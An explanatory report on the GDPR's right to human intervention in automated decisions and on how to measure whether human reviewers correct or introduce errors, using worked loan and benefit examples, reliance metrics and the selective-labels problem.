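# Measuring whether human intervention in automated decisions protects the people affected

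## The right to human intervention and what it is meant to protect

Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use software to decide whether a person gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, has restricted decisions made by software alone since May 2018. Where the law permits such decisions, the person affected usually has the right to human intervention. This right is based on the expectation that a human will notice and correct the software's mistakes. Researchers can test that expectation only once it is clear which human the law means, when that human acts, and what the intervention should achieve for the person affected.

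In data protection law, the data subject is the person the data describe, such as a loan applicant. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as the bank. Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer normally works for the organisation whose decision is in dispute.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives the data subject a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or a similarly significant effect on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The most detailed official interpretation is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) by the Article 29 Working Party, which was the joint advisory body of Europe's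 data protection authorities. Its examples of legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of child or housing benefit and refused entry to a country. Refusal of credit and rejection for a job can count as similarly significant, but an online advert for a fashion shop ordinarily does not.

The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to claim it. A prohibition binds the controller whether or not the data subject does anything, and the Working Party preferred this reading because it protects people who don't know that decisions about them are automated. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, on credit scores. Evaluators therefore have to judge Article 22 by what happens to everybody in the caseload, not only to those who invoke it.

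The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception does not apply if an effective and less intrusive method exists. It gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who may qualify because they cannot practically find suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. Tighter conditions apply to special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

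Where a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, the statute must contain suitable safeguards, and the Working Party expected the same minimum there. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists an explanation of the decision reached as a further safeguard.

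### A human before the decision, or a human after it

A human can become involved at two points. In prior human involvement, someone takes part before the decision is made, usually with the system's output in front of them. In intervention on request, the system has already decided, and a human re-examines the decision because the data subject asks for it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by LOTI, London's local-government innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, makes the same distinction. It treats human review both as a factor in whether a decision is "solely automated" and as a compliance task in its own right.

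The Working Party illustrated the boundary of Article 22 with an online loan. If a human decides whether to grant the loan on the basis of an automatically produced profile, Article 22 does not apply. It does apply if an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's profiles with no actual influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, lists further qualities such as diligence and independence.

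The Working Party set a similar standard, with additions, for intervention on request. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the data subject supplies.

These tests describe the reviewer's position and conduct. They do not require the reviewer to change a certain share of decisions or catch a certain share of errors. An employee with full authority, good training and a complete file can satisfy the guidelines without improving any decisions.

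Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human was meaningfully involved in making it, so the person affected does not get the safeguards in Article 22(3). A bank whose loan officers are meaningfully involved in every refusal therefore does not have to offer a review afterwards under that article. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that wider data protection law or public-sector frameworks still require human review in many British cases. But if the officer's involvement passes the legal test and adds little in practice, the applicant has lost the later review under Article 22 without getting a useful one earlier.

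### The refused loan and the automated baseline

Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects an online application for a car loan because the applicant's credit file still lists a debt she paid off a year ago. This is a wrongly adverse decision, one that went against the person but should have gone in her favour. Without human intervention, she would not get the loan, and might have to go without a car or borrow elsewhere at a higher cost. The automated baseline is the set of decisions the system would have made without any human, together with their consequences. The human's contribution is the difference between that baseline and what actually happened.

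If a loan officer reviews the decision, checks the file, finds the receipt and approves the loan, the applicant is better off than under the baseline. If he glances at the recommendation and confirms it, she is in the same position as without him, although the bank can truthfully report that a human decided. The officer can also leave an applicant worse off, which is easier to overlook. If he distrusts people who change jobs often and refuses someone the system would have correctly recommended for approval, that applicant would have done better with the system alone. Counting approvals or the files a human has looked at does not distinguish these cases, so any measurement of human intervention depends on the baseline.

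The officer who confirms the wrong refusal may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit automation, and distinguished two forms. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite having the evidence against it in front of them, or they may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Agreement with the machine does not by itself show bias, because an officer who reads every file carefully and works with a very accurate system will rarely disagree with it. His record of decisions will look much like that of a colleague who reads nothing, and the two can be told apart only by the cases where the system is wrong. Even in those cases, an officer may accept the error for reasons other than bias. He may have only three minutes per file, or he may know that nobody will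 blame him for a refusal, while he will be held responsible if he approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults.

The applicant can instead wait for the refusal and ask for a review. These reviews need to be measured separately, and not only because they happen later.

- With prior involvement the machine's decision never takes effect, so an investigator has to reconstruct the baseline, at the least from a record of what the system recommended before the officer saw it. With intervention on request the baseline decision is on file, in the form of the refusal letter.
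- A loan officer placed before the decision may handle every application, including those that the system would have approved, and can therefore do damage as well as good. Reviewers on request see almost only refusals, since few people contest a decision in their favour. A review can waste an applicant's time, but it seldom leaves her with a worse decision than the one she came with.
- Intervention on request reaches only those who ask. Imagine 1,000 automated refusals, 200 of them wrong. Fifty people ask for a review, and the reviewers reverse 30 decisions, all of them rightly. The reviewers have done well on the files they received, and 170 people remain wrongly refused. The decisive figure here is take-up, the share of people entitled to a review who ask for one, and it has no counterpart where a human sees each case beforehand.
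- The reviewer has information that the officer lacked. Our applicant can send in proof of the repayment, which makes the error far easier to see than it was in the original file.

Experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice while deciding are therefore evidence about human involvement before a decision is made. They may also give some evidence of how easily a score influences a reviewer, but not of whether refused applicants ever reach a reviewer.

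### Neighbouring rules, and a proposal to change Article 22

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Article 14 therefore covers many systems that only advise a human, which Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. But it gives a loan applicant no right to invoke, because it places the duty on the system's provider.

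These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported the political agreement in May 2026, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption to 29 June 2026. Because of the delay, nobody can yet study how well oversight works under a binding Article 14.

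The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has loosened its version. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. The general prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use special category data. Other significant decisions may be fully automated, provided that the controller informs the data subject and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that rests on safeguards. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, for most decisions, the bill removed the right not to have computers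 decide without meaningful human involvement. Protection now depends more on human intervention that people must request, and so on how many of them request it.

The protection in the British Act also depends on how it defines human involvement. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and the Secretary of State may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test is weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. In some circumstances, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, police forces and other law enforcement bodies may omit the safeguards if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. Nobody has to request this review, which avoids the problem of take-up, but the person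 affected may lose the chance to say anything.

The EU is negotiating changes to Article 22. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to recast it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to let controllers use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would shift the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also seem to have been unconvinced. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

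The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Accounts of its GDPR changes by the Society for Computers & Law and by White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mention personal data, AI training and sensitive data, but not an amendment to Article 22. That is consistent with the earlier deletion, though summaries can omit changes. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February. In mid-November, Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, still described the changes as a proposal. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, but the Commission's version could return in the negotiations.

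### What the right could protect

The GDPR's safeguards and recitals point to at least four interests of the person affected that human intervention is meant to protect, but neither the GDPR nor the guidelines contain a single statement of its purpose. A review can protect one of these interests without protecting another.

The most obvious thing the right protects is a correct result. The Working Party warned that errors or bias in the data or in the decision process can lead to incorrect classifications, as in the example of the applicant with the repaid debt. But a correct result does not always favour the data subject. If the bank was right to refuse her on the true facts, a good review confirms the refusal, and she gains only the knowledge that someone checked. It is also debatable whether a mistaken approval harms her, since she gets the money but may be unable to repay it.

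Decisions can become more accurate overall without treating people more equally. The Working Party imagined a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of the repayment record of other people who live nearby and use the same shops. A human reviewer might correct this unfairness or add their own prejudices. Intervention on request can also add to inequality, because people with time, confidence and a good command of the language may be more likely to ask for it. A bank could correct many errors this way and still widen the gap between groups of customers.

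The right to state one's view also protects people's chance to have a hearing. Many people want to explain themselves to someone who can act on the explanation, and may value this even when the decision stays the same. A hearing depends on information because, as the Working Party observed, people can challenge a decision only if they understand how it was made and on what basis. Error rates don't measure any of this. To find out whether people had a hearing, evaluators have to check whether reviewers took account of what they said, and ask those people how they experienced it.

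Finally, human intervention is meant to relieve harm quickly. The GDPR generally gives a controller one month to respond to a request for intervention, with a possible extension of two more. The Working Party recommended giving people a link to an appeals process when they receive the decision, along with an agreed timescale for the review and a named contact. Article 22 does not require the controller to suspend the decision in the meantime. If the bank reverses its refusal after seven weeks, it will record a corrected mistake, but the seller may already have sold the car to somebody else. A person whose housing benefit has stopped can miss two rent payments in that time.

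## Measures of benefit and harm

Evaluators can quantify accuracy, equal treatment and speed if they count the right things. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely and less severe. They also warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, so a measure has to count the harm overseers cause as well as the errors they correct.

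### The error table

For each case, an evaluator needs to know whether the system's answer and the final decision were each right. Both judgements depend on a reference verdict, the answer the evaluator treats as correct. Finding a trustworthy verdict is a separate problem. Given one, each case falls into one of four categories: both were right, both were wrong, only the system's answer was right, or only the final decision was right.

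| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Right decision kept | Introduced error |
| System wrong | Corrected error | Missed error |

Without human intervention, the wrong decisions would be the errors the human corrected plus those the human missed. After intervention, the missed errors remain, along with any the human introduced. Missed errors count in both totals, so the human's net effect is the number of corrected errors minus the number of introduced errors. If this is positive, fewer people receive a wrong decision than under the system alone.

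A log of reviews can supply these counts if reviewers enter more than their final decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, separates system errors that a reviewer corrects, system errors that a reviewer accepts, correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes, and ambiguous cases that a reviewer refers to someone else. Cases in the last category have no final decision yet, so an evaluator who drops them from the table leaves out people who are still waiting.

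Reviews on request concern refusals, so they can correct wrongful refusals and introduce wrongful approvals. Human involvement before the decision can correct and introduce errors of both kinds, so evaluators need one table for cases the system would have refused and another for cases it would have approved.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's system decides 10,000 applications. It refuses 2,000, 300 of them wrongly, and grants 8,000, 400 of them wrongly, so the automated baseline contains 700 errors. Two hundred of the refused applicants ask for a review, and 100 of them were wrongly refused. The reviewer reverses 80 of the 100 wrong refusals and 10 of the 100 correct ones.

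Now suppose the lender has an equally skilled human review every refusal, whether or not the applicant asks. She reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones.

| | System alone | Review on request | Review of every refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Reversal rate | – | 45% | 20.5% |
| Corrected errors | 0 | 80 | 240 |
| Introduced errors | 0 | 10 | 170 |
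| Wrong refusals that remain | 300 | 220 | 60 |
| Wrong approvals | 400 | 410 | 570 |
| Total errors | 700 | 630 | 630 |

A lender can reverse 45% of contested refusals, which looks generous and effective, and still leave 220 of the 300 people it wrongly refused without a loan. If it reviews every refusal, the reversal rate falls by more than half, but 160 more people get the loan they should have had. The net effect, correct reversals minus wrong ones, is 70 in both cases, because in the 1,800 additional files the reviewer corrects 160 wrong refusals and wrongly reverses 160 correct ones.

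Review on request corrects 27% of the wrong refusals, because a third of the wrongly refused people reach a reviewer, who corrects the decision for 80% of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the American food-assistance programme SNAP, similarly varies the share of errors that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer corrects, but there software selects the cases for review. The main scenario assumes that the software flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When either rate was raised to 100%, 21 jurisdictions met the simulation's target if they reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 if they also kept ordinary reviews. The results were the same for both rates, as expected, because the rates are multiplied together. When flagging fell to 60%, the counts were 17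 and 25. The drop was smaller with ordinary reviews because these can find errors in cases that the software did not flag. A lender could similarly check a sample of the refusals that nobody contests.

### Weighing wrong refusals against wrong approvals

The total of 630 treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad. A weighted loss drops that assumption. It counts each wrongly adverse decision as 1 and each wrongly favourable decision as w:

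Loss = wrongly adverse decisions + w × wrongly favourable decisions

If a wrong approval is w times as bad as a wrong refusal, the system alone has a loss of 300 + 400w, review on request 220 + 410w, and review of every refusal 60 + 570w. Review on request has a lower loss than the system alone if w is below 8. Review of every refusal has a lower loss than the system alone only if w is below about 1.4, and a lower loss than review on request only if w is below 1.

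The reviewers have the same skill, so the thresholds differ only because of the files they see. Let p be the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, s the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right refusals that the reviewer reverses. The review lowers the loss if

w < (s × p) / (f × (1 − p))

Half of the people who ask for a review were wrongly refused (p = 0.5), which gives 8. Among all refused applicants, only 15% were wrongly refused, which gives 1.4. Applicants who know that the system has made a mistake are more likely to ask for a review, which leaves the reviewer with less sorting to do. The calculation assumes that a reviewer with ten times as many files, most of them without new evidence from the applicant, would work just as well, and this assumption favors full review.

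The right value of w depends on whose loss it describes. A lender may lose far more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it could argue for a w above 8, at which it would be better off abolishing its reviews. But the lender's losses seem a poor basis for the weight when the right exists for the data subject's sake. At the other extreme, someone who cares only about applicants' access to credit might set w at zero. A reviewer who approved everyone would then get the best possible score, so the measure would no longer reflect accuracy. Some wrong approvals can also harm applicants. A benefit claimant, for instance, may have to repay money received by mistake.

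An evaluator doesn't have to settle this. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare three ways of deciding on bail: a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. They assign a loss of 1 to a release that ends in a missed court date or a new crime, and a loss of ℓ01, which corresponds to 1/w, to needless cash bail. They then test for which values of ℓ01 the data rule out that the judge does better without the recommendation, and for which values they rule out that the judge does better with it. For values in between, the data don't settle the comparison. The same approach would suit reviews of refusals, where small changes in the number of errors can move the threshold a lot. The figure of 8 rests on only ten introduced errors, and it would have been 16 with five errors and about 5 with fifteen.

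Ben-Michael and colleagues also list several error rates that have the same numerator but different denominators. In the example, 15% of the system's refusals are wrong, and review on request lowers this to 11.5%. This rate is relevant to someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know whether to trust the decision. The system wrongly refuses 3.8% of the 7,900 applicants who deserve a loan, and 2.8% of them are still without one after the reviews. Both pairs of numbers are correct, so an organisation can report whichever suits it.

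### Why override and reversal rates prove little

In the example, the same level of skill produced reversal rates of 45% and 20.5%. Very different reviewers can also have the same reversal rate. Suppose three reviewers each consider the same 200 contested refusals, half of them wrong, and each reverses 90. The first reverses 80 wrong refusals and 10 right ones, for a net effect of +70. The second reverses 45% of the refusals at random, about 45 wrong and 45 right, and leaves the number of errors about the same. The third is swayed by confident letters, reverses 10 wrong refusals and 80 right ones, and adds 70 errors. From the 90 reversals alone, we can conclude only that the net effect is between −90 and +90.

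Override rates in prior human involvement also don't show whether the overrides corrected errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) includes a calculation that applies to a system that is right two thirds of the time. If people follow two thirds of its recommendations, all their decisions may be right, because they override exactly the wrong recommendations, or only 33.3% may be right, because they override only correct ones.

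In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. Eight reported the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither measure shows whether the advice people followed was correct.

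If reviewers never change a decision, they correct no errors and introduce none, so their net effect is zero whatever else they do. Any rate of change above zero needs interpretation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a qualitative review of individual cases, because a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. The number of objections is no better as evidence, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that a complaint will be held against them.

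### Appropriate reliance

Experiments on prior human involvement usually measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single score combining the two can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain came from cases in which the advice was right, so it would not have helped people about whom the advice was wrong.

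*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for what people would have decided alone. In the study's design, a person decides without help, sees the advice, and then decides again.

| Person alone | Advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
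| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person adopts the advice, out of those where their unaided decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their decision, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues insist on recording the unaided decision partly because they think it matters ethically whether the advice led someone into an error or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

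In a test of the measures, 200 online participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with cases selected so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%, so participants mostly resisted bad advice but also ignored most of the good advice that would have corrected them. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly moved, at 69.45%. Overall accuracy, at 53.94% without explanations and 56.30% with them, would not have shown that the change was mainly in how often participants accepted good advice.

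The two ratios are incomplete measures of protection, however, because they leave out every case in which the person and the system agreed at the start. They do so because nobody can infer reliance from such cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 applicants, and a loan officer working alone would have refused 90 of them too. If he holds to his view in the other ten cases, his relative self-reliance is 100%, but 90 people are still wrongly refused. The ratios also ignore cases where the officer and the system were both wrong at first but the final decision was right, perhaps because their reasons differed and he looked again. The error table includes these cases as corrected errors.

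The unaided decision is also hard to obtain outside a laboratory, because a loan officer normally opens the file with the score already in it. People who review decisions on request know from the outset that the system's decision was a refusal, so the measures don't apply to them unless someone hides the refusal. The evidence gathered with these measures also comes mostly from amateurs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

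Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that measures scoring advice only as right or wrong confuse following the system too often or too seldom with following it on the wrong occasions. This leads to contradictory diagnoses. In some experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But the usual scoring attributed most of the loss in the same experiments to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

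Their alternative works in units of payoff. R is the best result a perfectly rational person could expect from the available information, and R∅ is the better of two blanket policies, always following the human or always following the AI. The difference, Δ, is the most that combining the two can add. Rᵐ is the best result open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did but chooses the occasions ideally, and B is what the participants achieved. Then

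Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ  
Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The 200 contested refusals give a simplified illustration, with w = 1 and an infallible reviewer as the benchmark. (Guo and colleagues use the best that the information allows, which is normally less than perfect.) Upholding all the refusals or reversing all of them gains nothing. The infallible reviewer gains 100, or 90 if limited to 90 reversals. Our reviewer gained 70, so he lost 10% of the benchmark gain by reversing too rarely and 20% by choosing the wrong files. The coin-tosser lost the same 10% by reversing too rarely and the other 90% by choosing files at random. More reversals would help neither of them much, but better evidence or more time per file might help both.

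### Gaps between groups

If the 300 wrongly refused applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and the groups are equally large and contain equally many people who deserve a loan, the system wrongly refuses deserving applicants at the same rate in both groups. Of the 100 wrongly refused people who ask for a review, 80 belong to group A and 20 to group B. The reviewer corrects 80% of the errors in each group, 64 in A and 16 in B, which leaves 86 people wrongly refused in group A and 134 in group B.

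An auditor who checks only the reviewer's files will find no unequal treatment. The gap comes entirely from how often people in each group ask for a review, so a better reviewer makes it wider. If he corrected every error that reached him, 70 people in group A and 130 in group B would still be wrongly refused, a difference of 60 instead of 48. Training reviewers to avoid prejudice would not narrow the gap, but giving group B more help in asking for reviews would. Reviewing every refusal would close it, leaving 30 people wrongly refused in each group, but would also add wrong approvals, which may fall unevenly between the groups.

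For loans, it may be fair to say that the reviews did group B no harm, since 134 is fewer than 150 and one applicant's success doesn't take anything from another. But if the system allocates something in fixed supply, such as interviews or social housing, each place that a member of group A regains on review can be a place that somebody in group B no longer gets.

### People behind the average

The right to human intervention belongs to individuals, but the net effect is an average that can hide harm to some of them. Suppose loan officers review applications before the decision, correct 100 wrong refusals and introduce 60 new ones. On balance, 40 more people get the loan they deserve, but 60 people are wrongly refused who would have received a loan without human involvement. Whether this trade is acceptable is a moral question, and readers can judge it only if the evaluator reports corrected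 and introduced errors separately.

Some study designs cannot separate the benefits of human intervention from its harms. Suppose a trial randomly sends some applications to the system alone and others to officers who see the system's recommendation, and finds wrong decisions in 5% and 4% of cases respectively. The officers may have corrected errors for 1% of applicants and harmed no one, or they may have corrected all of the system's errors and introduced new ones for 4%. To tell these apart, researchers need both the system's answer and the final decision for the same person.

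*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports both the benefit and the harm of correcting clinical AI systems. In its hospital cohort, 74% of the original errors were resolved by the next checkpoint after structured corrections, compared with 26% after a bare rejection and 24% without any intervention. But a new potentially harmful problem followed in 28%, 19% and 16% of cases, respectively. Telling the system only that it was wrong therefore achieved almost nothing. Whether structured corrections are worth their side effects depends on how serious the new problems are compared with the old ones, much as the choice between reviews depends on w.

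### Delay

The error table shows whether a decision was corrected, but not when. An evaluator can account for delay by counting the weeks people go without something they are entitled to. Suppose the 10,000 applications are claims for a weekly benefit that runs for a year. Without correction, the system's 300 wrong refusals would deprive claimants of 15,600 weeks of benefit. If review on request corrects 80 of them after six weeks, the loss falls by 24%. If the corrections take 26 weeks, it falls by only 13%, although the error table is the same.

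Human involvement before the decision can also cause delay, including for people whose claims the system would have decided correctly. Suppose an officer checks every claim, corrects 80% of the wrong refusals, makes no new ones, and delays each claim by a week. The wrongly refused claimants now lose 3,360 weeks in all, but the 7,600 people whom the system would have rightly paid at once lose 7,600 weeks. If the officer checks only proposed refusals, those 7,600 people are paid without delay.

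Counting weeks of delay still understates some harms and overstates others. Back payments can make up for much of a delayed benefit, but they don't restore a flat from which the claimant was evicted in the meantime. A reversal can also be short-lived if nobody corrects the underlying record and the system refuses the same person again at the next renewal. *Just AI Governance* lists several things to check in an objection procedure, including average processing time, the rate of recurrence, and whether someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines the case.

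### The reference verdict

All of these figures depend on knowing which decisions were right, and that verdict has to come from someone other than the reviewer, even though the reviewer's own verdict is the simplest to use. If the lender counts every reversal as a corrected error, its 90 reversals become 90 corrections, the number of introduced errors is zero by definition, and even the coin-tosser has a perfect record.

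Researchers can observe whether borrowers repay a loan, but not whether people who were refused one would have repaid it. This is the problem of selective labels. Even when researchers can observe outcomes, those outcomes can be the wrong standard. Ben-Michael and colleagues score a bail decision by what the arrestee would do if released without cash bail, and they acknowledge that the correct decision may depend on what the arrestee would do under either decision. For people who would commit a new offence with or without cash bail, scoring only by behaviour after release without it counts that release as an error, although cash bail would not have prevented the offence.

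Where the law lays down conditions, as it does for most benefits, a panel of experts can apply them to the file. Panels also make mistakes, which can badly distort the results when the system's errors are rare. Suppose 300 of 2,000 refusals are wrong, and experts re-decide all 2,000 with a 5% error rate. They will identify 285 of the wrong refusals but also mark 85 correct ones as wrong. The resulting count of 370 overstates the system's errors by almost a quarter, and the reviewer appears to have missed errors that never existed. If the experts can see what the system decided, their mistakes will probably lean towards its answer and hide errors instead, so they should judge without knowing the earlier decisions. The choice of judges and cases can also change the results considerably. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the measured success rate of structured corrections was 86.2% rather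 than 74% with a different set of labels on a larger sample of 236 hospital cases.

The panel also needs to know whether to judge a decision by the data the system had or by the actual facts. Refusing the applicant with the repaid debt was right according to her outdated credit file but wrong according to the facts. An engineer improving the scoring model may prefer the file as the standard, but the facts are better for measuring whether the right to intervention protects people, because a large part of what the right offers is the chance to supply missing facts.

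There may be no neutral panel to settle a dispute about fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to a job interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the ground truth the system's provider has set. The human overseer might reasonably think a difference of one person in ten is too small to show unfairness, and it is unclear whether the provider's standard binds him. If he leaves the list unchanged, he has missed an error by the provider's standard but not by his own, so evaluators must choose between the two standards before they can say whether automation bias influenced him.

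## Working out what the machine alone would have done

To fill in the error table, an evaluator has to know what the system would have decided without a human, and what would then have happened to the person. The evaluator can usually recover the system's decision from records or by running the system again, but often can't find out what would have happened to the person, because the human's decision took effect instead.

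### Recovering the system's decision

When a human takes part before the decision, an evaluator can work out what the system alone would have done only if the organisation logged its output or can run it again on the old cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, treats the ability to run software on cases that staff have already decided as an important difference between software and people. The evaluator also usually knows exactly which inputs the software used. The same test isn't possible with a loan officer, because once she has decided a case with the score in view, there is no record of what she would have done without it.

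Software can also run in the background on cases where staff never see its output. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. The evaluator then has a recommendation for every case, including those that staff decided unaided.

A re-run can still give the wrong result if the data have changed. Suppose the credit bureau has since deleted the repaid debt from our applicant's file. The system would now approve her, and the wrongful refusal she received would disappear from the baseline. An organisation avoids this by storing the inputs and the model version with each decision, and preferably the score as well.

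### Selective labels

The consequences are harder to recover because of the selective labels mentioned in the previous section. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In its example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases him. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because the judges being evaluated selected them.

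D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. When the software rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, he could easily check its decisions, because the company knew whether those borrowers had repaid. When the software approved applicants the officers had rejected, there was no repayment record, so the company could not tell how the software would balance wider access to credit against the company's solvency. He also notes that the errors a lender can observe mostly hurt the lender, while the ones it can't observe mostly hurt the applicant. A lender that judges its reviewers by visible outcomes will count the bad loans they approved but miss the good applicants they rejected.

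When a lender reviews refusals on request, it eventually learns the outcome of every decision that a reviewer changed, because each change turns a refusal into an approval. If repayment is the standard, a reversed refusal that ends in repayment is a corrected error, and one that ends in default is an introduced error. The lender can calculate the net effect of its reviews from these cases without a comparison group. But it doesn't learn whether the applicants whose refusals were upheld would have repaid, so it can't count missed errors or calculate what share of wrongly refused applicants the reviews helped.

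Selective labels also occur outside credit and bail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on them in hiring, child welfare, medical testing, financial audits and content moderation. The problem is worst where the right answer depends on what a person would have done.

Analysts sometimes assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded data. This assumption can fail if the officer knew something that the records lack, such as what the applicant told her on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for this possibility and then obtains only a range of results, for particular ways of scoring errors. To obtain a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded data account for the selection and that people of every kind had some chance of being selected.

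That last condition can fail even when the records are complete. If officers refuse everybody with a recent bankruptcy, an analyst has no data on how such people repay. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail for selective labels, even when the data include all the information the experts used. They suggest using the consistency of expert decisions to make up for missing outcomes. This may be reasonable when training a system, but an evaluator who did this would be assuming that the humans were right wherever they agreed, which is part of what the evaluation should test.

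Asking the reviewers which of the system's decisions were wrong has a similar flaw. If the system's output swayed their decisions, it will probably also sway their judgment of that output.

### People who ask for a review

An evaluator can't treat the reviewed cases as typical of all cases. In the lender example from the previous section, 100 of the 200 applicants who asked for a review (50%) had been wrongly refused, compared with 200 of the 1,800 who didn't ask (11%). The reviewer rightly reversed 40% of the refusals that reached him. Someone who applied that rate to all 2,000 refusals would conclude that the system had wrongly refused at least 800 applicants, when the true number was 300.

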